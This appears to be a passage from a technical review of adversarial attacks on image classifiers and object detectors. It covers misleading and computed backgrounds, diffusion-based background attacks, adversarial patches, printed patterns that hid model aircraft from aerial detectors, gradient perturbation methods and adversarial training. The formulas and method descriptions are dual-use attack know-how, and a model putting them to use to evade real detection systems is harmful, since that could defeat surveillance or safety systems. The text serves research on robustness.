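Li and colleagues suspected that the background mattered more than this list suggests. They noticed that backgrounds in ImageNet-A are larger, more cluttered and more unusual than those in ImageNet. Ten volunteers drew boxes around the objects, and the team classified only what was inside the boxes. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.2%.

As with the camera-trap pictures, cropping enlarges small objects as well as removing the background. To separate the two effects, the team sorted the crops by size and fed each group to the network at roughly the object's original scale. Accuracy was then 16.9%. By this estimate, removing the background accounts for 17 of the 25 points and enlarging the object for the other 8.

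The estimate probably overstates the effect of the background. The filter had removed every picture that ResNet-50 classified correctly, so almost any change would raise its score. Training it further on larger pictures and then testing it at that size, without any cropping, raised its accuracy to 3.9%. Cropping also moves the object to the centre. Results from networks that weren't used for the filtering are better evidence. Cropping raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy from 38.1% to 49.3%, even though the team used a smaller input size for the crops to offset some of the enlargement.

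Cropping did not solve most of the problem. Li and colleagues made a smaller set in which objects fill about as much of the picture as they usually do in ImageNet, leaving out pictures that ResNet-50 could recognise after cropping. The best network scored 49.6% on this set, while two trained people scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of it. Much of the remaining gap must come from the objects themselves, such as their unusual poses or parts that are out of view.

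Taesiri and colleagues tested 36 crops and zoom levels on ImageNet-A images. ResNet-50 gave the correct label for at least one of the 36 on 55.7% of the images, compared with 18% for random guessing with that many attempts. This method picks the most helpful surroundings for each object, whereas an adversary would pick the most harmful. Zooming in on the centre was enough to raise ResNet-50's accuracy from nearly 0% to 14.6%. It did not help CLIP, which seems to need some background to recognise an object. Zooming changes size and surroundings together, so these figures don't show which one matters more.

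Fatima (2025), in *Corner Cases*, found that most pretrained models rely heavily on the background when the object is small and far from the centre. This fits the log-odds formula, in which the background has more influence on the decision when the evidence from the object is weak. An adversary who has found a misleading background should be able to make it more effective by moving the camera back.

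## Computing a misleading background, on screen and in physical scenes

An adversary can paste an object onto existing photographs, but this fails if none of them misleads the classifier. An adversary who knows the classifier's parameters can instead calculate how to change the background, using almost the same procedure that engineers use to train the classifier.

### From searching to optimising

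Where training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, the attack holds them fixed and adjusts the background in small steps that raise it. Let x′ be the composite of an object and a background b, with the same mask m as before, and let y be the correct label. The adversary repeats

b ← b + η · (1 − m) · ∂L/∂x′, where L = −log p(y | x′; θ)

The derivative ∂L/∂x′ measures how fast the loss would rise if a given pixel became brighter, and η is the step size. The factor 1 − m is zero on the object, so only the background changes. For a targeted attack, the adversary replaces y with the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

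A computed background can be more misleading than any real one. In the cow and camel example, grass was 19-to-1 evidence for a cow because of how often it appears behind each animal, and the 50-to-1 evidence from a sharp camel outweighed it. A computed background isn't limited by these frequencies. The network scores every possible pattern of pixels, including ones no camera has recorded, and the adversary only needs one that the network treats as more than 50-to-1 evidence for a cow.

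Adjusting a background's pixels freely tends to make it look more like coloured static than a place. Researchers who want it to look like a scene create it with an image generator and optimise the generator's inputs instead of the pixels.

### ObjectCompose

Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectCompose*, combined several existing models to do this in four steps:

1. Segment the object. FastSAM, a model that traces outlines, receives the picture and the name of the object and returns the mask.
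2. Describe the scene. BLIP-2, a model that writes captions, produces a sentence about the picture.
3. Repaint the background. A version of Stable Diffusion trained to fill in missing parts of pictures receives the picture, the mask and a text. In 20 steps of noise removal, it paints a new background around the old object.
4. Adjust the generator's inputs until a classifier gets the picture wrong.

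In the third step, the generator estimates the noise twice, once without the text (n₀) and once with it (n₁), and then removes

n = n₀ + 7.5 · (n₁ − n₀)

The factor of 7.5 amplifies the effect of the text. The team could change only the text to request a scene that fits the label, the scene in the caption, or a vividly coloured or textured background, all without using a classifier.

The fourth step makes the background adversarial by changing two inputs. One is the set of latent variables z, which hold the half-finished picture in the generator's compressed format. The other is the text embedding e, the numbers into which the generator converts the caption. Both consist of continuous values, so gradients can guide small changes to them. The team let the generator finish the picture, showed it to a ResNet-50, and calculated which changes to z and e would raise the classifier's loss:

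max over z and e of −log p(y | picture painted from z and e)

They repeated this for 30 rounds. Adjusting both inputs worked better than adjusting either alone. The final embedding no longer has to correspond to any sentence a person could write.

The mask directs the changes to the background, but it protects the object less strictly than pasting does, because the generator works on a compressed version of the picture and converting that back into pixels may alter fine detail.

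Malik and colleagues showed why this matters with LANCE, an earlier method that edits a whole picture by changing words in its description. Seven classifiers averaged 85.4% accuracy on LANCE's images. When the team covered the background, average accuracy was 71.6% on LANCE's images and 84.4% on the originals. LANCE must therefore have damaged the objects themselves, so the 85.4% can't be attributed to the new surroundings alone.

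### How large the drops are

Malik and colleagues started with about 30,000 ImageNet pictures that a group of seven networks mostly classified correctly. They removed pictures without a clear border between object and background, such as those of mountain tents, and pictures in which FastSAM outlined the object poorly. This left 5,505 pictures from 582 classes. Because the adversarial step takes a lot of computation, they ran it on a subset of 1,000 pictures from 500 classes. The table gives average accuracies on that subset for the same seven networks and two families of vision-language models, CLIP and its successor EVA-CLIP.

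| Background | ImageNet networks | CLIP | EVA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.7% | 77.4% | 91.7% |
| Painted to fit the label | 94.7% | 81.6% | 91.7% |
| Painted from the caption | 91.1% | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| Coloured | 83.4% | 59.1% | 80.6% |
| Textured | 81.6% | 58.9% | 80.1% |
| Computed against ResNet-50 | 21.7% | 32.9% | 64.2% |

The paper's introduction gives average drops in accuracy of 13.64 points for ordinary background changes and 68.71 points for adversarial ones. Both drops are measured against ImageNet-E, an older set of pictures whose backgrounds another team had edited with a diffusion model, rather than against the original pictures. For ordinary changes, accuracy falls from 95.19% on ImageNet-E to 81.55% on the textured backgrounds. The corresponding adversarial accuracies are 90.21% and 21.65%, a difference of 68.56 points. The body of the paper also gives 68.56,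 so the introduction's 68.71 is probably a slip. Compared with the original pictures, the drops are larger, at 16.16 points for ordinary changes and 76.06 for adversarial ones.

The drop in accuracy from ordinary changes also depends on the wording of the request. The team tried four descriptions of a texture and reported the one that lowered accuracy most. On the full set of 5,505 pictures, the description with the smallest effect lowered accuracy by 9 points, and the one with the largest effect lowered it by 18.

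The test with covered backgrounds gives a rough estimate of how much of the loss of accuracy comes from misleading backgrounds and how much from losing helpful ones. With no background, the seven ImageNet networks scored 84.4%, about the same as with a coloured or textured one. A strange colour or texture therefore does little more harm than removing the scenery. But the computed backgrounds reduce accuracy to about a quarter of what the networks reach with the object alone, so they must be supplying strong evidence for wrong labels.

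The attack also worked on networks it was not computed against. ResNet-50, the network used to compute it, got 2% of the pictures right, and the other six averaged about 25%, down from 98%. CLIP and EVA-CLIP lost less accuracy, and the strongest EVA-CLIP models still recognised almost three quarters of the objects. A background computed directly against one of those models would presumably fool it more often, since ResNet-50 is an older and smaller network.

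Generating a background to fit the label raised CLIP's accuracy by 4 points. Malik and colleagues suggest this is because the generator uses CLIP's text encoder, so it produces what CLIP associates with the label. Fathi and colleagues' CLIP-style model was also slightly more accurate on such backgrounds.

Malik and colleagues conclude that object detectors withstand new backgrounds better than classifiers do. They tested this on 1,127 everyday scenes from COCO:

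| Background | Classification accuracy | Detector's average precision for boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.2% | 58.0% |
| Coloured | 66.7% | 48.1% |
| Textured | 64.0% | 45.8% |
| Computed | 58.7% | 37.1% |

The evidence for this is mixed. Relative to their starting scores, the detector lost less than the classifiers on coloured and textured backgrounds, but slightly more on computed ones (36% against 33%). These proportions are only loosely comparable because accuracy and average precision are different measures.

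The computed backgrounds look less like photographs than the other repainted ones. On a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures, they scored 67.6, compared with 31.0 for backgrounds painted from captions. The objective also doesn't prevent the generator from painting a recognisable second object. If it painted a dog next to a teapot, a classifier that answered "dog" would be naming something in the picture.

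### A second object that carries the attack

*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that deliberately includes a second object. The paper studies targeted attacks on pictures of one particular thing, such as a certain dog or teapot, called the subject. Earlier generator-based attacks often spoiled the subject. One of them, NatADiff, blends features of the target class into the picture. When the team adapted NatADiff to their task, an independent segmentation model could find the subject in both the attacked and unattacked pictures in only 409 of 600 cases. In most of the other cases, the subject was already missing from the unattacked picture.

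Jiang and colleagues therefore add a small, slightly blurred object to the background, the carrier, which absorbs part of the alteration. They create the picture in one of three ways:

- They generate a background that contains the carrier, paste the subject onto it, and then attack the finished picture.
- They repaint the background around the subject so that it contains the carrier, and then attack the finished picture.
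- They attack while the generator is still repainting the background.

To attack a finished picture, they add some noise back to it and let the generator remove the noise. At each denoising step, the classifier's gradient pushes the result towards the target label. The gradient acts on the whole picture, so the subject can change as well as the background. The first two methods therefore do not strictly produce adversarial backgrounds.

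The carrier protects the subject because the attack scales every update to a fixed overall size. Let g_S, g_C and g_R be the parts of the gradient that fall on the subject, the carrier and the rest of the picture. The subject's share of the update is

‖g_S‖ / √(‖g_S‖² + ‖g_C‖² + ‖g_R‖²)

Suppose the gradient has an L2 norm of 3 on the subject and 4 on the rest, for a total norm of 5. Without a carrier, the subject's share is 3/5, or 60%. If a carrier adds a gradient of norm 12, the total rises to 13 and the share falls to 3/13, or 23%. The subject then changes less at each step, although the total update is as large as before.

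Jiang and colleagues prove this inequality assuming that adding a carrier doesn't change the other two gradients. In practice, a carrier replaces some other piece of background and can change how the network responds to the subject. The proof also covers only the size of the updates, so the team had to measure how well the finished pictures preserved the subject.

They attacked a ResNet-50 with all 600 combinations of 20 subjects and 30 target classes. A separate network scored how similar the subject looked before and after, with 1 meaning identical. At ten times the normal strength, the attack always produced the target label, with or without a carrier. The subject's similarity was 0.79 without a carrier, 0.93 with one in pasted scenes, and 0.98 with one in repainted scenes. The subject's outline hardly moved in any of these cases, so the difference lies in its surface appearance.

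The direction of this result is convincing, but the similarity for repainted scenes looks odd. It is 0.9809 at both normal and tenfold strength, although the overlap of the outlines fell from 0.993 to 0.970. The identical values could be real, but they may be a copying error. The paper also gives measurements at tenfold strength only for carriers that depict the target class.

### Why the choice of carrier matters

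The team tried three kinds of carrier. For the target "ping-pong ball", these were a balloon, a hybrid that in one picture looked like a ping-pong ball with a balloon's strings, and a ping-pong ball. They then tested the attacked pictures on five networks not used in the attack, and counted a success if the target was among a network's five highest-scoring labels.

| Carrier | Pasted scene | Repainted scene | Attacked during repainting |
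|---|---|---|---|
| A different object | 7.2% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| A hybrid | 15.2% | 3.1% | 5.3% |
| The target object | 34.2% | 52.1% | 55.1% |

Without a carrier, the rate was 2.2%. The hybrids made no difference in the last two columns because the generator often failed to add the requested features when painting around an existing subject.

Carriers transfer well only if they depict the target, but those carriers are the least informative about the classifier. If a picture shows a dog with an ambulance in the background, a classifier that can give only one label and answers "ambulance" has arguably labeled the less important object, but that object is in the picture.

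The figures from before the attack support this doubt. With a target carrier, ResNet-50 already listed the target among its top five labels in 150 of the 600 pasted scenes, and in about 280 of 600 for each of the other two methods. With a different object as the carrier, it did so in at most 11 cases.

On average, the five unseen networks already listed the target among their top five guesses in 36% of the pictures with a target carrier. After the attack they did so in 47%, a net gain of 11 points. This understates the attack's effect, because it also brought the target into the top five in pictures where it had been absent. The success rate, averaged over target carriers and different objects, was between 17% and 26% when every picture in which a network had already listed the target was excluded, and between 21% and 30% for all pictures.

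Jiang and colleagues also had people check 5,400 attacked pictures, with three annotators for each. The annotators chose the label that best described the primary subject from the real subject, the target and two unrelated classes. The majority chose the real subject for 5,398 pictures, which is strong evidence that it remained the main thing in the picture. But the researchers did not ask whether the annotators could also see the target, so the study does not show that people would have called the classifier's answer wrong.

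Labeling a balloon "ping-pong ball" is better evidence of failure, since nothing in the picture fits that label. On the attacked ResNet-50, the first two methods caused this kind of error in at least 95% of cases and the third in 30%. They rarely did so on unseen networks. The results on the attacked network are also harder to interpret because some subjects, such as a poop emoji, have no exact ImageNet label, so the classifier had no correct answer to give.

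To check whether the carrier was responsible for the attacks' success, the team painted it white in the pasted scenes, and 597 of the 1,130 successful attacks then failed. This suggests the carrier mattered in about half of cases, although the white rectangle itself might have disturbed the prediction. In the rest, changes elsewhere in the picture were enough to keep the target label.

### Patterns that survive a camera

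All of these attacks alter an image file. An adversary who changes a physical scene instead needs something that still works when photographed from an unknown angle and in unknown light. A pattern optimised for one exact arrangement of pixels usually stops working when it is shifted, scaled or dimmed.

Brown, Mané and colleagues dealt with this in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) by optimising a small picture, the patch, over many situations at once. If A(p, x, k) is the image that results from placing patch p into photograph x with a random position, size and rotation k, the best patch for a target label t is

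p* = argmax over p of E[log p(t | A(p, x, k))]

E stands for the average over photographs and placements. At every step, the procedure draws new photographs and placements at random and adjusts the patch to work better on them. Researchers call this expectation over transformation, and later work also varies brightness, noise and blur. Zhong and colleagues used the same idea to choose the shadows for their physical tests.

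A patch, like a single backdrop for all objects, is less effective in any one scene than a background computed for that scene, but the adversary doesn't need to know the scene in advance. In Brown and colleagues' best-known demonstration, a network labelled a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed patch on the table next to the banana, without covering any of it, the network's label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

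The patch looked somewhat like a toaster, so it may have worked simply by depicting one, as a carrier that depicts the target might. Brown and colleagues tested this with a picture of a real toaster as a control, which fooled the networks less often than the patch did. The patch's effect must therefore have come from more than its resemblance to a toaster.

### Aircraft on a printed background

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CBA*, applied the method to the ground around an object. They wanted to hide parked aircraft from the kind of detectors used on aerial photographs, without covering or painting the planes. Maps of what influenced these detectors had shown that they responded to the area around a plane as well as the plane itself.

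The objective differs from that of a classifier attack because a detector can fail by reporting nothing. For each box that it draws, a detector gives a score for how likely the box is to contain an object. With n boxes and scores s₁ … sₙ, the team looked for a pattern p that minimises

(1/n) · Σᵢ sᵢ + α · TV(p)

The second term is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It keeps the pattern smooth, since cameras can't capture abrupt changes from one pixel to the next. The weight α balances the two terms. An aircraft-shaped mask excluded the plane from the optimisation, and randomly varying the noise, scale, rotation and lighting was meant to keep the pattern effective when photographed.

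The physical tests used 18 model aircraft at 1:400 scale, photographed on printed patterns. For each of 20 detectors, the team averaged the confidence scores over the 18 models, counting any score below 0.2 as zero. Without a pattern, the averages ranged from 0.71 to nearly 1, so the detectors readily recognised the models as aircraft.

When the team tested each detector with a pattern computed against it, ten detectors found none of the 18 aircraft. For the others, average confidence was at most 0.44. The team also printed a pattern computed against only one detector, a small version of YOLOv5, and tested it on the rest. Seven found no aircraft. The team reported that the remaining averages were at most 0.21, but the paper's full results include 0.39 for a larger version of YOLOv5.

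How well a pattern fooled other detectors depended heavily on the detector used to compute it. A pattern made against YOLOv2, an old and easily fooled model, hid every aircraft from YOLOv2, but most of the other detectors still detected aircraft with high confidence. Lian and colleagues suggest that a weak detector contains too little information to produce a pattern that works on stronger ones.

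The effect depended on the particular pattern under the plane, not just on having a busy one there. When the team used patches from an earlier attack at the same size and in the same position, the detector's output barely changed. The computed patterns kept working when the team changed the lighting and the camera angle.

The attack was weaker on aerial photographs of real aircraft, where the team digitally inserted the patterns beside the aircraft instead of underneath them. When the pattern was made using the detector under test, average precision fell to between 29% and 75% of its value without a pattern. The two tests differ in several ways, so they don't show that a physical attack is easier than a digital one.

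*Contextual Adversarial Attack against Aerial Detection in the Physical World* (2023), the conference version of this work, includes four of the same detectors. It reports that patterns transferred from YOLOv5 lowered average confidence on the other three from 0.893, 0.967 and 0.914 to 0.128, 0.029 and 0.034. But those starting values are the results of a rival attack. Without any attack, the three detectors averaged between 0.988 and 0.998, so the drops were slightly larger than reported.

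The main uncertainty is scale. A 10-centimetre model, which fits on a sheet of paper, stands in for a 40-metre aircraft. A real attack would need a printed surface as large as the aircraft. Haze, dirt and weather would affect the print, and a camera would record it from far away with much less detail. The experiment shows that a photographed pattern can hide a recognisable aircraft shape from many detectors, but neither of these two papers tests whether this would work at an airfield.

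### Laboratory models and commercial systems

These experiments used models that researchers can download and inspect. Jiang and colleagues say they did not use their attack on any real service. Malik and colleagues worked with image files, and Lian and colleagues used scale models and detectors they had trained themselves. These studies therefore provide no evidence that such attacks have been used outside research.

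Attacks can fare differently against commercial products, which usually contain more than a single network. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of cars on the market. Some attacks worked every time against one function of one system but did not carry over to others, and overall success was much lower than academic results had suggested.

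Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to memory. Many commercial systems keep a recognised sign in memory until the car has passed it, so an attack that hides the sign has to succeed in every frame. If the car records 50 frames on its approach, and the attack has a 95% chance of succeeding in each frame independently, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Real frames resemble each other, so the true chance would be higher, but still below 95%.

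Memory can also help an adversary who wants the car to register a sign that does not exist. One success may be enough, because the system then stores the false sign. Under the same assumptions, an attack that works in only 5% of frames would succeed at least once in 92% of approaches.

These tests concerned attacks on signs, so they give only indirect evidence about backgrounds. A system that analyses single aerial photographs has no earlier frames to use, so the results for individual pictures are the relevant ones. For a car, the scenery behind an object shifts as the car moves, so a background computed to hide the object would have to keep working throughout the approach.

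## How scene changes relate to imperceptible perturbations

In most research on adversarial examples, the adversary keeps the scene as it is and alters the pixel values too slightly for people to see, which causes the classifier to mislabel the picture. A person can still recognise the object after either this kind of change or a change of surroundings, but a defence against one often does not help against the other. Some defences against small perturbations make classifiers more dependent on the background.

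### Many tiny changes

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change r that gives an image x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Here f is the classifier, and ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The exact minimum is hard to find for a neural network, so the team minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the label l. They made AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, label varied pictures "ostrich". Across 64 pictures, the typical change to a pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

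The direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits almost unreadable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes of about 0.06, computed to cause errors, reduced accuracy to zero. Some also worked on other networks. Changes computed for a network with 200 units per layer fooled one with 100 units per layer on 20.3% of the digits, and those computed for the smaller network fooled the larger one on 6.6%. Stronger random noise fooled neither.

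Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation based on simple addition. They limited the change η to at most ε in any one pixel value. Suppose a linear classifier calculates the log-odds of "cow" as w·x, a weighted sum of the pixel values. The most harmful change moves each value by ε against the sign of its weight, so η = −ε·sign(w), and the log-odds fall by

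ε · n · w̄

where n is the number of pixel values and w̄ is the average size of a weight. The limit ε does not depend on the size of the picture, but the effect grows with n.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average weight is 0.01 and each value changes by a single step of 1/255 in the direction that lowers the log-odds, the log-odds fall by 5.9. A picture of a cow classified with log-odds of 5 (a probability of 99.3%) drops to −0.9 (29%). Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. With weights of equal size, they would typically move the log-odds by only about 0.015.

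For a neural network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the derivative of the loss:

η = ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

The fast gradient sign method uses the same derivative that an adversary uses to compute a misleading background, but it changes the whole picture in one step and alters each pixel by no more than a set amount, ε. The method fooled GoogLeNet with an ε of 0.007. With an ε of 0.25, it raised the error of a linear classifier that separates the digits 3 and 7 from 1.6% to 99%. A change that large is visible, though people can still read the digits.

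The explanation is exact for linear classifiers but less certain for deep networks. A network built from common components is linear within small regions of its input space, and the explanation assumes that the original and altered pictures lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the two pictures lay in different regions. It also found more non-linearity in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The gradient step may therefore work for a different reason than the one Goodfellow and colleagues gave.

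### One large change

A new background can shift the log-odds as much as the small perturbation does. In the cow and camel example, grass is 19-to-1 evidence for a cow and sand is 19-to-1 evidence for a camel, so replacing grass with sand lowers the log-odds of "cow" by 2·ln 19, which is also about 5.9. The new background does this with one change that anybody would notice, rather than by adding up about 150,000 changes that mean nothing to a person.

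| | Small perturbation | Change of scene |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the change | At most ε in each pixel value | None outside the object |
| Pixels of the object | May change slightly | Stay the same |
| What a person notices | Nothing, if ε is small enough | A different place |
| What the adversary needs | Usually a gradient, from the target or a similar model | Sometimes only a good guess about the training pictures |

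Some attacks fall between scene changes and imperceptible perturbations. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) perturbs the object and the background differently because viewers pay less attention to the background, so a visible change there may go unnoticed.

According to *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018), most attacks that use small perturbations spread their changes over the whole picture, regardless of where the object is, and covering the background protects against some of them. The object still seems to be more sensitive than the background. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) tested attacks that change a single pixel of a small CIFAR-10 photograph. These attacks fooled a VGG-16 network on 43.4% of pictures when they could change any pixel, 41.6% when the pixel had to be on the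 object, and 18.2% when it had to be in the background.

A one-pixel attack makes a large change in one spot, so its success rates may not apply to changes spread thinly over the picture. They also don't measure how much the network relies on the scenery. A lake is still recognizable after one pixel changes, so a network could classify that picture correctly and still misclassify the same object in front of a desert.

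### Useful cues and robust cues

The linear argument explains how small changes add up, but not why a network would give weight to patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many of these patterns are real evidence for the label. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

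E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is γ-robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an adversary has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

The set Δ(x) contains the changes that an adversary may make to image x. A useful feature is one that correlates with the correct label, and it is non-robust if changes in Δ(x) can break that correlation. Ordinary training selects features only for their usefulness, so a network learns both robust and non-robust ones.

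To show that non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures that all seemed to have the wrong label:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They chose a wrong label for each training picture and perturbed the picture slightly until the network gave that label.
3. They stored the perturbed picture with the wrong label, so that a picture of a cat might now count as a "deer".
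4. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with the same wrong label for every picture of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

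The last row is the strongest evidence. If every cat in the training set is labeled "deer", a network that learns what cats look like will mislabel the cats in the test set as "deer". The new network could label them "cat" only by using the faint patterns that the perturbations had added to other pictures. On CIFAR-10 it was right more than four times as often as random guessing.

In the reverse experiment, the team rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features used by a network that resists small perturbations. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly resistant classifier. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

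### The objection that some adversarial examples are bugs

The comment *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* raised the objection that the new network merely copies the old one, a process called distillation, because the old network's answers supply all the labels. Ilyas and colleagues pointed out in reply that the experiment also works when the new network has a different architecture, so it can't be copying the old network's parameters. They accept that it learns the old network's features, which is their own explanation for the result.

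Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that the result depends on how one finds the perturbations. To exclude any pattern that networks in general treat as evidence, he computed changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained separately for the same task, still gave the correct label. He then repeated the experiment, moving every class one place along the list of labels. The perturbations in the table have a limit on how much each pixel value can change.

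| Result | Standard perturbations | Nakkiran's perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fooled a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New classifier gave the correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New classifier gave the label that its training set assigned to such objects | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the original network almost every time, but a new network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing useful from them. It learned to call cats "deer" from the visible animals, as a person would have. Nakkiran calls such perturbations bugs because they exploit accidents of one network's training.

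In another example, he used pictures that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple rule for this task could withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel value. A ResNet-18 that memorised the wrong labels was fooled by changes of 0.01, although the data contained no faint pattern for it to learn.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that non-robust features explain every adversarial example. Nakkiran agrees that standard attacks find some real features, so the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Eliminating the adversarial examples that are just bugs would still leave those that exploit useful patterns. Adversarial examples that fool several networks seem mostly to exploit such patterns, which matters most to an attacker who cannot inspect the target network.

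Nakkiran also describes how scenery could enter a small perturbation. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so the gradient that changes a classifier's label from "dog" to "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer. He offers this as a plausible illustration but did not measure it.

### Background swaps under the same definition

Ilyas and colleagues tested small perturbations, but their definition lets Δ(x) be any set of changes. It therefore also applies to scenery if the adversary may replace the background but not change the animal.

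Take the cows and camels again, with equal numbers of each. Let y be +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and let f be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Half of all the pictures show grass, so f has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, as the definition requires. Since 95% of the animals stand on their usual ground,

E[y · f(x)] = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90

The ground is a very useful cue, with an average y·f of 0.90, but it isn't robust. An adversary who can choose the background will put every cow on sand and every camel on grass, which makes y·f equal to −1 for every picture. A rule that uses only the blurred animal, and is right five times out of six, has a usefulness of 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. Swapping backgrounds doesn't change the animal, so its usefulness as a cue stays at 0.67.

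If the adversary may only change each pixel value by 1/255, the result for the ground is different. No such change turns a green field into a beige one, so a cue that measures the average colour of the ground stays useful. Whether a cue is robust depends on what the adversary may do:

| Cue | Under small perturbations | Under background swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Outline of the animal | Robust | Robust |
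| Faint patterns in its fur | Not robust | Robust |
| Colour of the ground | Robust | Not robust |
| Faint patterns in the ground | Not robust | Not robust |

The table is a simplification, because the result also depends on how a network measures each cue. Nakkiran makes this criticism more generally, arguing that for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that gives the same values on all real images, so the definition describes classifiers as much as data. The table still shows why a defence against small perturbations need not help against changes of scenery. Such a defence teaches a network to avoid faint patterns, including those in the animal's fur, but leaves the colour of the ground as a reliable cue.

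### Adversarial training and the background

The usual defence is adversarial training. Instead of minimising the loss on the original pictures, engineers minimise it on the worst allowed version of each picture:

min over θ of E[max over δ in Δ(x) of L(x + δ, y; θ)]

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on equal parts original and perturbed digits, which lowered its error under their attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Later versions of this training search for each perturbation in several steps, and most use one of two limits on its size. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each pixel value, while an ℓ₂ limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

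Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, tested how this training affects the use of backgrounds. They collected about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes, with an outline of each object, and added random noise either to the object or to the background. If a_obj and a_bg are a model's accuracies with noise on the object and on the background, and ā is the average of the two, its relative foreground sensitivity is

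RFS = (a_bg − a_obj) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator adjusts for the model's overall accuracy under noise. A model that is 80% accurate with a noisy background and 60% accurate with a noisy object has an RFS of 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. A negative value means noise in the background reduces accuracy more than noise in the object.

ResNets with ℓ₂ adversarial training had the lowest RFS of any group of models in the study, far below that of ordinary ResNets. They were also among the models that lost the most accuracy when the team painted the backgrounds grey. Both groups of ResNets scored at least 90% on the unaltered pictures, so a large difference in ordinary accuracy on this task can't explain the result. However, a low RFS can mean that a model is less sensitive to the object rather than more sensitive to the background. Noise is also an indirect test, because it obscures the background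 without replacing it with a misleading one.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, suggested a cause and tested it with real changes of background. Their theory concerns linear regression, where θ contains the weights on the cues. The loss under the worst perturbation is

E[(|error on the original input| + ε‖θ‖)²]

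Under an ℓ₂ limit, ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A model that puts a weight of 1 on the animal is penalised for a size of 1. If the ground nearly always matches the animal, the model can put 0.5 on each and make almost the same predictions, while the penalised size falls to 0.71. The adversary then has to split its limited perturbation between two cues. Bombari and Mondelli found a similar effect when engineers penalise large parameters.

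Under an ℓ∞ limit, ‖θ‖ is the sum of the absolute weights, so splitting the weight equally between the animal and the ground leaves it at 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Splitting lowers the sum only if the ground varies more strongly than the animal. If the ground varies ten times as much, a weight of 0.05 on it has the same effect as a weight of 0.5 on the animal, and the sum falls to 0.55.

The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. The team compared how much accuracy fell on unusual backgrounds in 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten for each limit, and in ordinary ResNets.

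| Dataset | ℓ₂ networks with a larger drop | ℓ∞ networks with a larger drop |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 (random instead of matching backgrounds) | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds (unusual instead of usual backgrounds) | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With the strongest ℓ₂ training, a ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy on ImageNet-9 when random backgrounds replaced matching ones, compared with 9.7% for the same network with ordinary training. The ℓ₂ training also reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to 56.1%, and less accurate classifiers tend to lose more on strange backgrounds. But the ResNet-50 with the strongest ℓ∞ training was slightly less accurate still, at 54.5%, and the ℓ∞ networks showed no consistent increase in the loss from random backgrounds, so low accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

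The paper's abstract says that adversarially trained classifiers rely more on backgrounds, without distinguishing between ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ training. The evidence is good for ℓ₂ training and mixed for ℓ∞ training. The two studies also disagree about the effect of the size of the perturbations used in training. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues found that it hardly affected the RFS, while the later paper found that the RFS fell as the perturbations grew under ℓ₂ training.

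A model's reliance on misleading cues may depend more on its training data than on its training method, according to work cited by Fatima that ranked ImageNet pictures by such cues.

### When small perturbations reduce reliance on the background

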